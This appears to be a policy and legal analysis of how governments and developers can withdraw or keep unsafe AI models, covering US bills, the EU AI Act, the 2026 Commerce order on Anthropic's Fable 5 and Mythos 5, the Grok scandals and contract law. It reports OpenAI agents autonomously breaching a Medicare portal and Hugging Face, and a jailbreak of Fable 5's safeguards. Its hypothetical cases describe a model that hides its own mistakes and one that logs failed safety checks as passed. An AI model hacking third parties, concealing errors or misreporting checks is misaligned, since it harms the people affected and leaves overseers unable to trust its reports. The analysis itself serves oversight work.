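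The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on November 19 and then a discussion draft. The bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the public or the company's own staff used them. Testing before internal use matters because a model can do damage without going on sale. In July 2026, OpenAI's models hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, in an attack that Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes as inadvertent and autonomous.

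The draft would require models to meet federal safety standards and let the commerce secretary block a release. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. Developers would be liable for certain unintended actions that their models took against third parties, so a company might hold back a model it had doubts about even if officials did nothing.

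Jacobs described a "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). This comes closest to the power that is now missing, because it does not seem to depend on catching the model before release. It would start almost immediately, while most of the other measures would take 18 months, so the secretary might have to make emergency decisions before the permanent testing system was fully working. "Serious and immediate" is also a fairly high bar, and a model that regularly lied to its testers might be very worrying without meeting it.

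A new law could also weaken the government's position, even if its procedures are clear, by setting the wrong threshold for using them. Anthropic circulated a draft bill that leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, wrote that the bill would arguably make it legally harder to block a dangerous release than it already was.

#### What about models that security agencies use?

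Neither the sponsors' November release nor the comparison by Hashim and colleagues describes an exemption for national-security use in any of the three proposals, or a special power over such use. Whether the proposals would cover it would depend largely on how they define words such as "release" and "deployment". If a developer built a version of its model for one classified customer and never offered it to the public, the Pentagon could argue that the version had not been released. The SAFE AI Act's coverage of internal deployment suggests a broader approach, but a company's internal use is different from use by its military customer.

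An order to a developer would also leave existing copies running on classified networks, unless it applied to the agency or the companies hosting them. The commerce secretary and the defense secretary both work for the president, who would probably settle any disagreement between them. Commerce seems very unlikely to prevail during a war without very strong evidence of danger.

Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, deals more directly with shutting models down. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it in July 2026. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026). The bill would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown if it judged a system capable of catastrophic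 harm.

That requirement would be hard to reconcile with military use. Anthropic told a court that it had no kill switch for Claude on classified networks, and the Pentagon had treated the possibility that one existed as a security threat. Congress could solve this by giving control of the switch to the agency or its host, but the developer would then have to rely on them to use it.

All these proposals will be hard to pass. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three main proposals with a Republican backer, and any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January would have to be reintroduced. Trump could also veto any of them. He seems unlikely to support a new regulator because he has said he already has enough power, although the reviews his administration demands are fairly close to what Schiff proposes.

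### The European Union's recall power

The European Union already has a law of the kind Congress is debating. Article 93 of its AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can first evaluate the model and discuss remedies with the company. A company that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could begin using these enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the underlying duties.

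The Act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national-security purposes. If a company sold a dangerous model both to the public and to a European army, the Commission could still recall it from the civilian market, but the army's own system could fall outside the Act and remain in use.

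## Has a government withdrawn an AI model over safety concerns?

A government has withdrawn AI models over safety concerns at least once. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted two new Anthropic models because it feared people would misuse them, and the company took both offline worldwide for more than two weeks. Parts of the NSA also lost access. There are few other cases. The Pentagon expanded its use of xAI's and OpenAI's models after both companies had public safety failures, and the best-known foreign bans on chatbots were mainly about data.

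### The order of June 12, 2026

In September, ABC News mentioned a temporary ban, probably the one on Claude Fable 5. The same order covered Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released both on June 9, and they share the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. It offered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program.

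Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own employees, access to either model. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

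Outlook Business' *Anthropic’s Mythos still accessible to early users despite US shutdown order* reports that Anthropic said it had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

The government did not ban either model outright, because Americans could lawfully have kept using them. Commerce was able to force a worldwide withdrawal through an export law only because Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality. A developer that had verified nationality in advance could have kept its American customers, and the same order would have been a much weaker recall.

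### What was the government worried about?

Lutnick's letter gave no specific reason. The fullest account of the government's position comes from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, as described in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a "jailbreak", a way of getting around Fable 5's safeguards. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and Anthropic refused.

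Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the administration, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, would not confirm this at a House hearing in July. He said the decision was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", S&P Global (2026) reported.

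Other reports emphasize concerns about China. Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026) attributes the order to concern that a group linked to China had accessed Mythos. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) says officials worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

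These accounts are compatible, because a weak safeguard is more alarming if a hostile intelligence service might exploit it. But the remedies differ, since a developer can repair a safeguard but has to vet customers to keep out a spy. The eventual settlement included measures of both kinds.

Safety is the best fit of the four reasons for removing a model, because the government feared that foreign users would misuse it. Foreign ownership was not the issue, since Anthropic is an American company. Officials did not publicly argue that the model malfunctioned or pursued aims of its own.

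### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

Anthropic said the technique was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a vulnerability it had found. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration. Sacks, by contrast, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

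On the public evidence, Anthropic has the better argument about this demonstration, because attackers gain little from a technique if weaker models can already do the same thing. But the government could still reasonably worry about what else the safeguards might miss. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so only those safeguards kept the public from using hacking abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release widely.

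Before the launch, Anthropic, the US and British governments and outside testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic also says that researchers at Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation later agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If that is right, Commerce's experts and its export-control officials may have seen the risk quite differently.

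Anthropic objected more broadly that no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak. It argued that if one narrow bypass justified a recall, developers would have to stop releasing frontier models almost entirely. The government did not apply such a rule to the whole industry. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans for similar export controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities.

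### An export law used as a recall power

The legal basis was narrower than the order's effect. Lutnick cited two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets Commerce require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

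Commerce can impose the second kind of requirement by notifying a single company, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a license. The letter takes effect immediately, without public notice or comment. Commerce had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Kessler told the House committee that these letters don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications, and that this one had no interagency review.

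The regulation's military-intelligence provision covers particular countries, but the order covered foreign nationals from every country, including close allies. The same license requirement applied to a French hospital employee using Fable 5 to summarize a report and to a Russian intelligence officer. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

It is also unclear whether using a hosted model counts as exporting it. The user sends a prompt and gets an answer, while the weights stay on the provider's servers. The Commerce Department said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

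Commerce has two possible answers. The first is that access can become a transfer through "distillation", in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train another model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States don't cover that version. Access that merely makes it possible to copy a model laboriously would seem to deserve the same treatment.

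The second answer is that the model's outputs are controlled technology, because the regulations cover information needed to develop or use other controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein thinks this is arguable, but it would support a control on working exploit code better than a ban on every answer the model gives. The letter named the two models but no particular outputs.

No court resolved any of this. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from ordinary judicial review, a future challenger would probably have to show that Commerce had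 plainly exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

### Did security agencies keep the models?

Some NSA staff lost access to Mythos 5, according to two anonymous sources in Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). One said the agency might still have access to earlier versions under previous arrangements. The NSA had been using the older Mythos Preview since the spring, when it was one of about 40 organizations with access, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

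The affected staff apparently included red teams, who attack the government's own networks to find weaknesses. A US official told The Economist's defense editor that these teams had lost access to Mythos because they were authorized to use it only through Project Glasswing. Some private companies kept Mythos Preview, including Cisco and Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity firm. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, which Anthropic had invited to join the program, learned that it would not get access.

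The NSA's loss of Mythos 5 is the best evidence against the view that governments always preserve their own access. But probably no one in Washington decided that the NSA should give up the model. The order restricted foreign nationals, and the NSA employs only US citizens. The agency probably lost access because Anthropic shut off the service to everyone. That would suggest the NSA relied on a service Anthropic could turn off, unlike the copies of Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks, which the company could not reach.

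The Pentagon, the NSA's parent department, did not have to approve the order and might not have objected anyway. Hegseth publicly celebrated the export control as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic.

When officials began to ease the restriction, they gave priority to organizations defending important systems. On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, to more than 100 US institutions, including government agencies and major companies. Fable 5, which had more safeguards, remained blocked, so the public still could not use it.

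There is a reasonable safety argument for that order. A vetted organization that protects a power grid is less likely to misuse a hacking tool than an anonymous member of the public, and it may need the tool to find flaws before attackers do. The policy also kept the strongest capabilities available to the state, so this episode can't show which aim mattered more.

### How the ban ended

The government and Anthropic negotiated daily after the shutdown. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and other senior officials, while Amodei took a less active role to reduce friction, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

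Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report, and says the classifier succeeds more than 99 percent of the time. It also interrupts harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. The classifier sends the requests it blocks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Lutnick wrote to Brown on June 26 that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for certain trusted partners. He kept the right to change the list of approved organizations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 he lifted the license requirement for both models. 9to5Mac reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity it found. Anthropic restored access on July 1.

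Anthropic also promised designated government agencies early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security. It agreed to provide staff and computing power for testing and to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks. The government ended the episode with more access to Anthropic's models than it had before.

The company said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that was fair, transparent and based on technical facts. Amodei had proposed a similar power in an essay published days before the letter arrived.

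### Was it a genuine safety decision?

Anthropic was suing the administration over the supply-chain-risk designation at the time, so the order could have been further punishment. Hegseth's celebration supports that suspicion. CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, criticizes the government for disabling a model within 24 hours of a corporate complaint, even though US and British officials had reviewed it before launch.

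But there are also good reasons to think officials were worried about the model. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, they had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that the company had resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily. Amazon is a major Anthropic investor, so it had little commercial reason to exaggerate a fault in the company's flagship product. And the restriction ended in less than three weeks, after Anthropic changed its safeguards.

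The administration also asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its GPT-5.6 model. On June 26, OpenAI released it only to partners approved by the government, calling this a short-term step toward a wider release in the following weeks. Officials were therefore cautious even about a company they were not fighting in court. OpenAI did not face an order or a sudden shutdown, possibly because it agreed to the request. At the July hearing, Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate.

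The case therefore probably counts as a genuine removal on safety grounds, even if bad relations made the government quicker to force it. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticizes the administration's repeated changes of course and notes that the ban also applied to cyber defenders in partner countries, whom the United States presumably wants to be well protected.

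### Grok after two scandals

The Anthropic order began with a regulator. xAI's Grok is a useful example of how customers respond, because the US government was buying it while its failures were in the news.

On July 8, 2025, xAI's Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologized and blamed an update that was active for about 16 hours. On July 14, the Pentagon announced an agreement with xAI worth up to $200 million, the same ceiling as its agreements with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The Pentagon later said that several frontier models had produced questionable outputs and that the risks did not justify excluding xAI.

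GSA was more hesitant. WIRED reported in August 2025 that the agency had been preparing to offer Grok to the rest of the government but dropped xAI shortly before the announcement. Some people involved thought the antisemitic posts were the reason. If so, this was a small removal on safety grounds by an American agency acting as a buyer. But WIRED also reported that later that month a GSA official told staff to put Grok back "ASAP" on White House instructions. In September GSA announced that agencies could buy 18 months of access to Grok for 42 cents each.

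The second scandal began around the end of 2025, when X users got Grok to turn photographs of real women, and sometimes children, into sexualized images. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January 2026, and the Philippines soon did the same. All three restored access within weeks. The governments were acting as regulators protecting the public from misuse, rather than giving up a tool that their own security agencies relied on.

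On January 12, two days after Indonesia blocked Grok, Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would add it to GenAI.mil later that month. In February the department agreed to let xAI into classified systems. Around the same time, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials at several agencies had raised concerns about Grok's safety and reliability. Grok did not reach GenAI.mil until late August, but the image scandal probably doesn't explain the delay, since ChatGPT joined at the same time.

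Some of this is defensible, because the public failures involved the version of Grok on X, and a government version can have different instructions and no image generator. An agency could reasonably conclude that a bad update to a social-media bot was weak evidence of problems in a tool for analyzing documents. That argument is weaker against the officials' concerns about reliability, because changing the instructions may not fix a problem in the underlying model.

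### OpenAI after its agents' attacks

The OpenAI incidents were more serious evidence of how a model behaves. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a system that can carry out long tasks by itself, breached an Australian Medicare data portal. Australia's government did not find out until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The attack on Hugging Face followed in July. When Amodei called for slower AI development in September, he cited that attack and warned that a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

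No agency in either country appears to have announced ending a contract with OpenAI over these attacks. The Pentagon still added ChatGPT to GenAI.mil at the end of August, after the Hugging Face attack. The department did not publicly explain why the attack did not change its plans, so it is unclear whether officials reviewed and accepted the risk or treated the attack as irrelevant to their own systems.

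The Medicare breach probably could not have affected the August decision, because even the Australian government did not yet know about it. The Hugging Face attack came at a bad time for anyone who wanted to pause OpenAI's work, because the Pentagon was still replacing Claude and dropping OpenAI would have left it with fewer suppliers.

An agency could also have responded without changing the contract, for example by preventing OpenAI's agents from reaching the internet. A chatbot that drafts text on an isolated network can't break into another company's servers. This might be a better response than termination, and the public wouldn't necessarily hear about it.

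### ChatGPT in Italy and the bans on DeepSeek

Italy suspended ChatGPT in 2023 mostly over data protection rather than safety. On March 30, the country's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal information. A bug had exposed some users' chat titles and payment details, and the authority doubted that OpenAI had a legal basis for training its models on personal data. It also objected that the company did not check users' ages, which was closer to a safety concern.

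OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on April 28 after giving users more information about their data and more control over it, and adding an age check. As in the Anthropic case, officials issued an order with limited legal scope, the company responded by withdrawing the whole service, and a few changes were enough to restore it.

In early 2025 Australia banned the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek from government devices, and Taiwan, South Korean ministries and several American agencies and states also restricted it. They were worried about foreign ownership and data security, because they believed the service sent information to China, where the authorities could demand it. They did not have to show that the model gave dangerous answers.

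DeepSeek's weights are openly available, so an agency could in principle run a copy on its own servers without sending data to China. A ban on the app is therefore different from a finding that the model is unsafe. It is also harder to lift through negotiation, because DeepSeek can't promise to be outside the Chinese government's reach, whereas OpenAI can promise to contain its agents. That may help explain why Australia banned DeepSeek over a potential risk but does not seem to have banned OpenAI after an actual breach.

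| Case | Who acted | Who lost access | Main reason | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2023 | Italy's data-protection authority | Users in Italy | Data security | Restored after about four weeks |
| DeepSeek, 2025 | Australia, Taiwan and others | Mainly government staff | Data security and foreign ownership | Mostly open-ended |
| Grok's planned GSA offering, 2025 | GSA | Agencies that could have bought it | Probably safety | Reversed on White House instructions |
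| Grok, 2026 | Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines | Users in those countries | Safety (misuse) | Restored within weeks |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | US Commerce Department | All users, including parts of the NSA | Safety (misuse) | Restored after less than three weeks |

### Decisions the public can't see

These few cases are not a random sample. A fight between the president and a famous company attracts more reporters than a department quietly dropping a model after a bad test. WIRED learned through leaks that GSA had briefly removed Grok, and the reports about the NSA's use of Mythos also relied on anonymous sources.

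Secrecy could bias the public record in either direction. An officer who found that a classified model invented targets would normally have no duty to tell the public, whether they switched it off or kept using it.

Even the unclassified decisions are hard to examine. Commerce did not name the organizations on its June 26 list, and the White House would not name the companies taking part in its unpublished framework for reviewing models before release. Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) asked for the framework's text, the names, and the legal authority behind the reviews. Officials may since have persuaded a developer to hold back or change a dangerous model before the public had heard of it.

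## What would happen if a model already in government use proved unsafe?

An agency that decided a model was unsafe could stop using it the same day and probably end its contract within a week. A developer that discovered the danger first might find it much harder to withdraw the model, because government contract terms can require the developer to keep the service running. Both cases below, including their numbers, are hypothetical.

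### Hypothetical case 1: an agency wants to remove a model

Suppose a Pentagon intelligence office uses a model to summarize field reports and list any mistakes it finds in its summaries. Testers compare these lists with the notes the model writes while it works. Across 500 summaries, the notes mention 40 mistakes that the model neither corrected nor listed. The office concludes that the model conceals errors.

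The office rents a hosted version of the model from the developer on standard commercial terms, with eight months left in the contract year. It also has a copy on a classified network, as part of an integrator's software.

The official in charge of the office's computer systems can block the hosted version and shut down the copy without changing either contract. The office could then take any of four steps against the supplier.

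| Step | Who decides | Evidence needed | Likely time | What stays running if nobody shuts it down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-work order | Contracting officer | None | Same day, for up to 90 days | The classified copy |
| Termination for convenience | Contracting officer | At most, a judgment that it serves the government's interest | Days | The classified copy |
| Non-renewal | Contracting officer | None | Eight months | Both versions until the contract year ends, then the copy |
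| Designation | Defense secretary | Written findings of a supply-chain risk and of no reasonable milder measure | Days if urgent, otherwise probably two months or more | Copies already installed, and use outside Pentagon work |

A stop-work order would give the office time to repeat its tests before deciding anything permanent. The standard commercial terms do not include a stop-work clause, so the office could issue the order only if someone had added one to the contract. For the hosted version, the developer's work is mostly running the model, so the order would probably end access. The copy would keep running because it needs no daily work from the developer.

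Termination for convenience would permanently end the hosted service. The office would have to deal with the integrator separately, by ending part of that contract or negotiating a substitute model.

The office might prefer to terminate for cause to avoid paying the developer's closing costs, but it would then have to show a breach. *Contract Terms and Conditions—Commercial Items* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010), an older edition of the standard commercial clause, lets the government demand that a contractor redo "nonconforming services" at no extra charge. But a bad summary is nonconforming only if it falls short of a standard in the contract, such as a level of accuracy.

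The March 2026 draft of GSA's proposed AI clause would require contractors to make commercial efforts to ensure that a system is truthful and acknowledges uncertainty. A model that detects its own mistakes but doesn't disclose them seems to fail that test fairly clearly.

Under the June revision, an agency must also tell the contractor enough to understand the alleged violation and fix it, according to Crowell & Moring. This is fair to the developer, but it creates a problem when the model's fault is concealment, because a developer that learns exactly how the testers caught its model might train it to pass that test without making it more honest. The March draft had let agencies keep their tests secret.

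The contracting officer takes little legal risk by alleging a breach, because the standard commercial terms treat a wrongful termination for cause as a termination for convenience.

Not renewing the contract takes even less effort, because the option to extend it lapses if nobody exercises it. The office would not have to write down why it had lost confidence in the model. That is convenient for the office, but other agencies using the same model might not learn of the problem.

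A designation would be the hardest step to justify. Yale Journal on Regulation's *D.C. Circuit Review* notes that the Pentagon designated Anthropic instead of winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels. But that dispute was about deliberate restrictions, whereas the developer in this example did not choose to make its model hide mistakes.

The D.C. Circuit might still help the government. At oral argument in May 2026, Judge Katsas worried that an AI model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work" and was "still unpredictable", Bloomberg Government reported. But his remarks were not a ruling, and the September opinion relied on what Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse. Section 3252 looks even less likely to help. The court had "no quarrel" with the California ruling on that section's narrower definition, according to Bot Mutiny.

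A designation would be useful mainly because it could keep the developer out of many integrators' contracts at once, so an office with only one integrator would have little reason to wait for it. None of the four steps would correct the summaries analysts had already relied on, so someone would have to check them.

### Hypothetical case 2: the developer wants to withdraw a model

Now suppose the developer finds that its model sometimes records a failed safety check as passed when a long task goes wrong. Retraining the model to fix this will take three months. The developer announces that it will shut the model down for every customer in 48 hours and offers an older, weaker model until the fix is ready.

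A military command has been using the hosted model to plan supply convoys. Its commander wants to keep it, because the staff know about the fault and can repeat the safety checks by hand. This position is defensible, since changing software during an operation is also risky and the older model might make more mistakes of other kinds.

#### Can the developer suspend the service?

Commercial suppliers often reserve a right to suspend customers, but that right may not cover cases where the model itself proves unsafe. Amazon's terms for its Bedrock service, for example, address customers who break the rules or ignore its inquiries. They do not clearly let a supplier withdraw a model from a customer who has done nothing wrong.

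Government terms can also override the supplier's. Under GSA's *Contract Terms and Conditions—Commercial Products and Commercial Services* (2026), a supplier may not "unilaterally revoke, terminate or suspend" the government's rights except as the contract allows. The supplier needs the government's consent for any change of terms that lowers the overall level of service, so it could not rewrite its terms on its own to promise only the older model.

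GSA's *Commercial Supplier Agreements Class Deviation* (2015), an earlier draft that carries an industry coalition's comments and edits, had an exception that would have fitted this case well. The exception would have allowed a supplier to suspend a product "generally withdrawn from the commercial market". It is unclear whether GSA or the coalition proposed those words. The January 2026 text omits them, and the command could argue that the omission was deliberate.

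The wording may have changed since January. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) set out a staged rewrite of GSA's rules, with many parts due to change by October 19. Contracting officers can decide whether to apply the changes to existing contracts, so some orders could keep the old terms for years.

GSA's March draft of the AI clause would have required a contractor to make a reasonable effort to give the government 30 days with a successor model before discontinuing a major version. That is sensible for an ordinary upgrade, but it could keep a dangerous model running for a month.

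A developer can avoid much of this trouble if, before signing, it negotiates a right to withdraw an unsafe model. The two sides could use an "other transaction" agreement, which doesn't have to include GSA's terms, to set who decides that a model is unsafe and how much notice the agency gets. The command would probably ask for a veto over withdrawal during operations, which might make the negotiation difficult.

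#### What could the command claim?

If the developer shut the model down without the right to do so, the command could terminate the contract for cause and claim the extra cost of a replacement. It probably could not force the developer to switch the model back on through an ordinary contract claim, because the tribunals that hear federal contract disputes mostly award money. For a small order, a developer might accept the loss.

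The developer would have a partial defense. The standard commercial terms include a promise that the product is fit for the purpose described in the contract, and the developer could argue that it cannot keep this promise with a model it knows to be faulty. The command might reply by accepting the risk in writing, which would weaken the developer's defense but make the model no safer.

A government order would be a much better defense, because the standard terms excuse a contractor when the government's sovereign acts prevent performance. If Commerce barred the command's model, as it restricted Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, the developer could cite the order as the reason for the shutdown. A developer convinced of a danger may therefore be better off asking a regulator to act than withdrawing the model on its own, if the regulator agrees quickly enough.

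#### Could a rated order require the discontinued service?

The command could also try the Defense Production Act, if Title I is still in force. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026) shows that the administration was still invoking the Act in late October, although it did so to fund increased fuel production rather than to issue compulsory orders.

The developer would be in a poor position if the command's original contract already carried a priority rating, as the Pentagon's practice suggests it might. Under the version of the Commerce rule in FEMA's *Mandatory Acceptance and Rejection Orders*, a company must fill the rated orders it has accepted. The optional grounds for rejection apply when a company is deciding whether to accept an order. A developer that deliberately shut down a service it had agreed to provide under a rated order could be accused of a willful violation.

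Without an existing rating, the command would have to place a new order. The developer could argue that it may reject an order for "a service not performed", a phrase that would literally apply once it had shut the model down for everyone.

Other departments' rules would help the developer less. The Agriculture Department's rule, in eCFR's *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders*, excuses only a service "not capable of being performed", and the Transportation Department's rule in the eCFR uses the same narrower wording. A developer that still has the weights is plainly capable of running the model. Since Commerce chose different words, a court might well decide that a genuine decision to discontinue a service is enough under its rule.

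The command could respond by placing the order during the 48 hours before the shutdown, while the developer is still performing the service. It could also cite the separate exception for items a company keeps for its own use. A company that has sold such an item in the past two years must accept rated orders up to the amount, or share of production, that it sold.

A responsible developer would probably keep the faulty model running in its laboratory to study the fault, but it could not use the own-use exception until two years after the last sale. It could still rely on the separate exception for services it no longer performs, though the two-year rule suggests that Commerce did not want companies to escape rated orders by withdrawing a product shortly before an order arrived.

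Commerce could settle the dispute by directing the developer to accept the order. It could also issue an allocation order, which under the eCFR can require a company to divert services from one use to another. Under another eCFR provision, a developer that said it could comply only in part would have to do as much as it could until Commerce changed or canceled the order.

The government's case here looks stronger than its case for forced retraining, because the developer was selling this model a week ago. The developer's best reply is that it no longer offers the model to anyone. That reply would be more convincing if the model had been withdrawn for a year rather than a few days.

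#### Would withdrawal "deny" the model's use?

The Pentagon has already described a developer's power to withdraw a model as a security risk. Emil Michael's memorandum cited "material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working", according to Bot Mutiny. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyers argued in May that Anthropic might cut off access at any time because of its "ideological" views.

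The D.C. Circuit interprets "deny" in Section 4713 broadly. Read literally, its interpretation could cover a developer that withdraws a model for safety reasons, because the court's test is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted by CCIA. The statutory definition, which the court sets out in full, also covers manipulating a product's "disposition, or retirement". A developer that retires a model so that nobody can use it has arguably done that, even if it has good reasons.

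A court probably would not go that far. Software companies retire old products all the time, and on this reading any of them could become a national-security risk for doing so. The Anthropic decision also rested on restrictions that affected what Claude would do for the military, whereas the developer here has found a defect and withdrawn the model from everyone. Even the America First Policy Institute, which supported the Pentagon, accepts that a company may "decline its business". If the full D.C. Circuit rehears the case and adopts Judge Henderson's view, an open and honest withdrawal would almost certainly fall outside the definition.

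A designation would not restore the commander's access to the model either, because it stops the Pentagon from buying from the developer. But the threat of a designation might keep a developer from withdrawing a model. Henderson warned that Anthropic's likely replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. A company with several Pentagon contracts might leave a faulty model running with a warning attached.

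#### A hosted model and a copy on a government network

If the developer hosts the model itself, it can switch the model off first, and much of this law would matter only afterwards, when the command tries to regain access. If a cloud provider hosts the model, the developer may have to persuade the provider to shut it off, and the provider has to consider its own contract with the government.

If the command already has a copy of the model on its own network, it can keep using that copy without an order. The developer can send a warning and offer a repaired version, but it cannot access the copy. The developer might try to end the command's license. Even if it had that right, a court would be unlikely to order the command to stop using the model, because a federal statute, 28 U.S.C. § 1498, generally limits copyright owners to money when the US government infringes their rights.

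A copy of the model already installed on military systems would keep its fault until the military replaced it. The D.C. Circuit wrote that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", and a developer could use the military's need for newer versions as leverage. But that leverage might take months to work, while the fault could cause harm on the next convoy that relied on the model.

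### Comparing removal and retention

| | Removing a model | Keeping a copy the agency holds | Keeping a hosted model that the developer wants to withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal threshold | Almost none for termination | None, unless the license has ended | A valid rated or allocation order, if the developer will not agree |
| Speed | Hours to block it, possibly months to replace it | Immediate | Up to 15 working days for an answer to an ordinary order, and longer if the developer sues |
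| Cost to the official | Blame for lost capability, and for delays while staff find a substitute | Little, unless the fault causes visible harm | Having to defend an order for a product its maker calls unsafe |

The official's incentives differ from the agency's. An official who removes a useful model can expect complaints the next morning, but one who keeps it may never face consequences, because its fault may cause no harm or nobody may trace the harm to the model. Harm is especially likely to go untraced if the model conceals its errors.

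#### The argument that the law favors keeping models

The law makes it easier for an agency to keep a model than to stop using it, because keeping it requires no action. The White House budget office's 2025 guidance tells civilian agencies to stop using high-impact AI that fails its minimum safeguards, but it excludes national-security systems. A security agency can therefore keep using a doubtful model without formally finding that it is safe.

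The contract terms add to this imbalance. An agency can end the contract almost whenever it wants, while a supplier under GSA's terms must keep performing unless the contract lets it stop. The supplier may therefore have the weakest right to act on a fault, even though it is the party most likely to understand it.

Section 4713 makes the imbalance worse if the D.C. Circuit's reading survives, because it applies more readily to a deliberate withdrawal than to an accidental malfunction. A cautious developer could therefore face a greater risk of designation than a careless one. This seems to be the best argument on this side, though a court would probably look for a way to avoid that result.

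#### The argument that removal is easier

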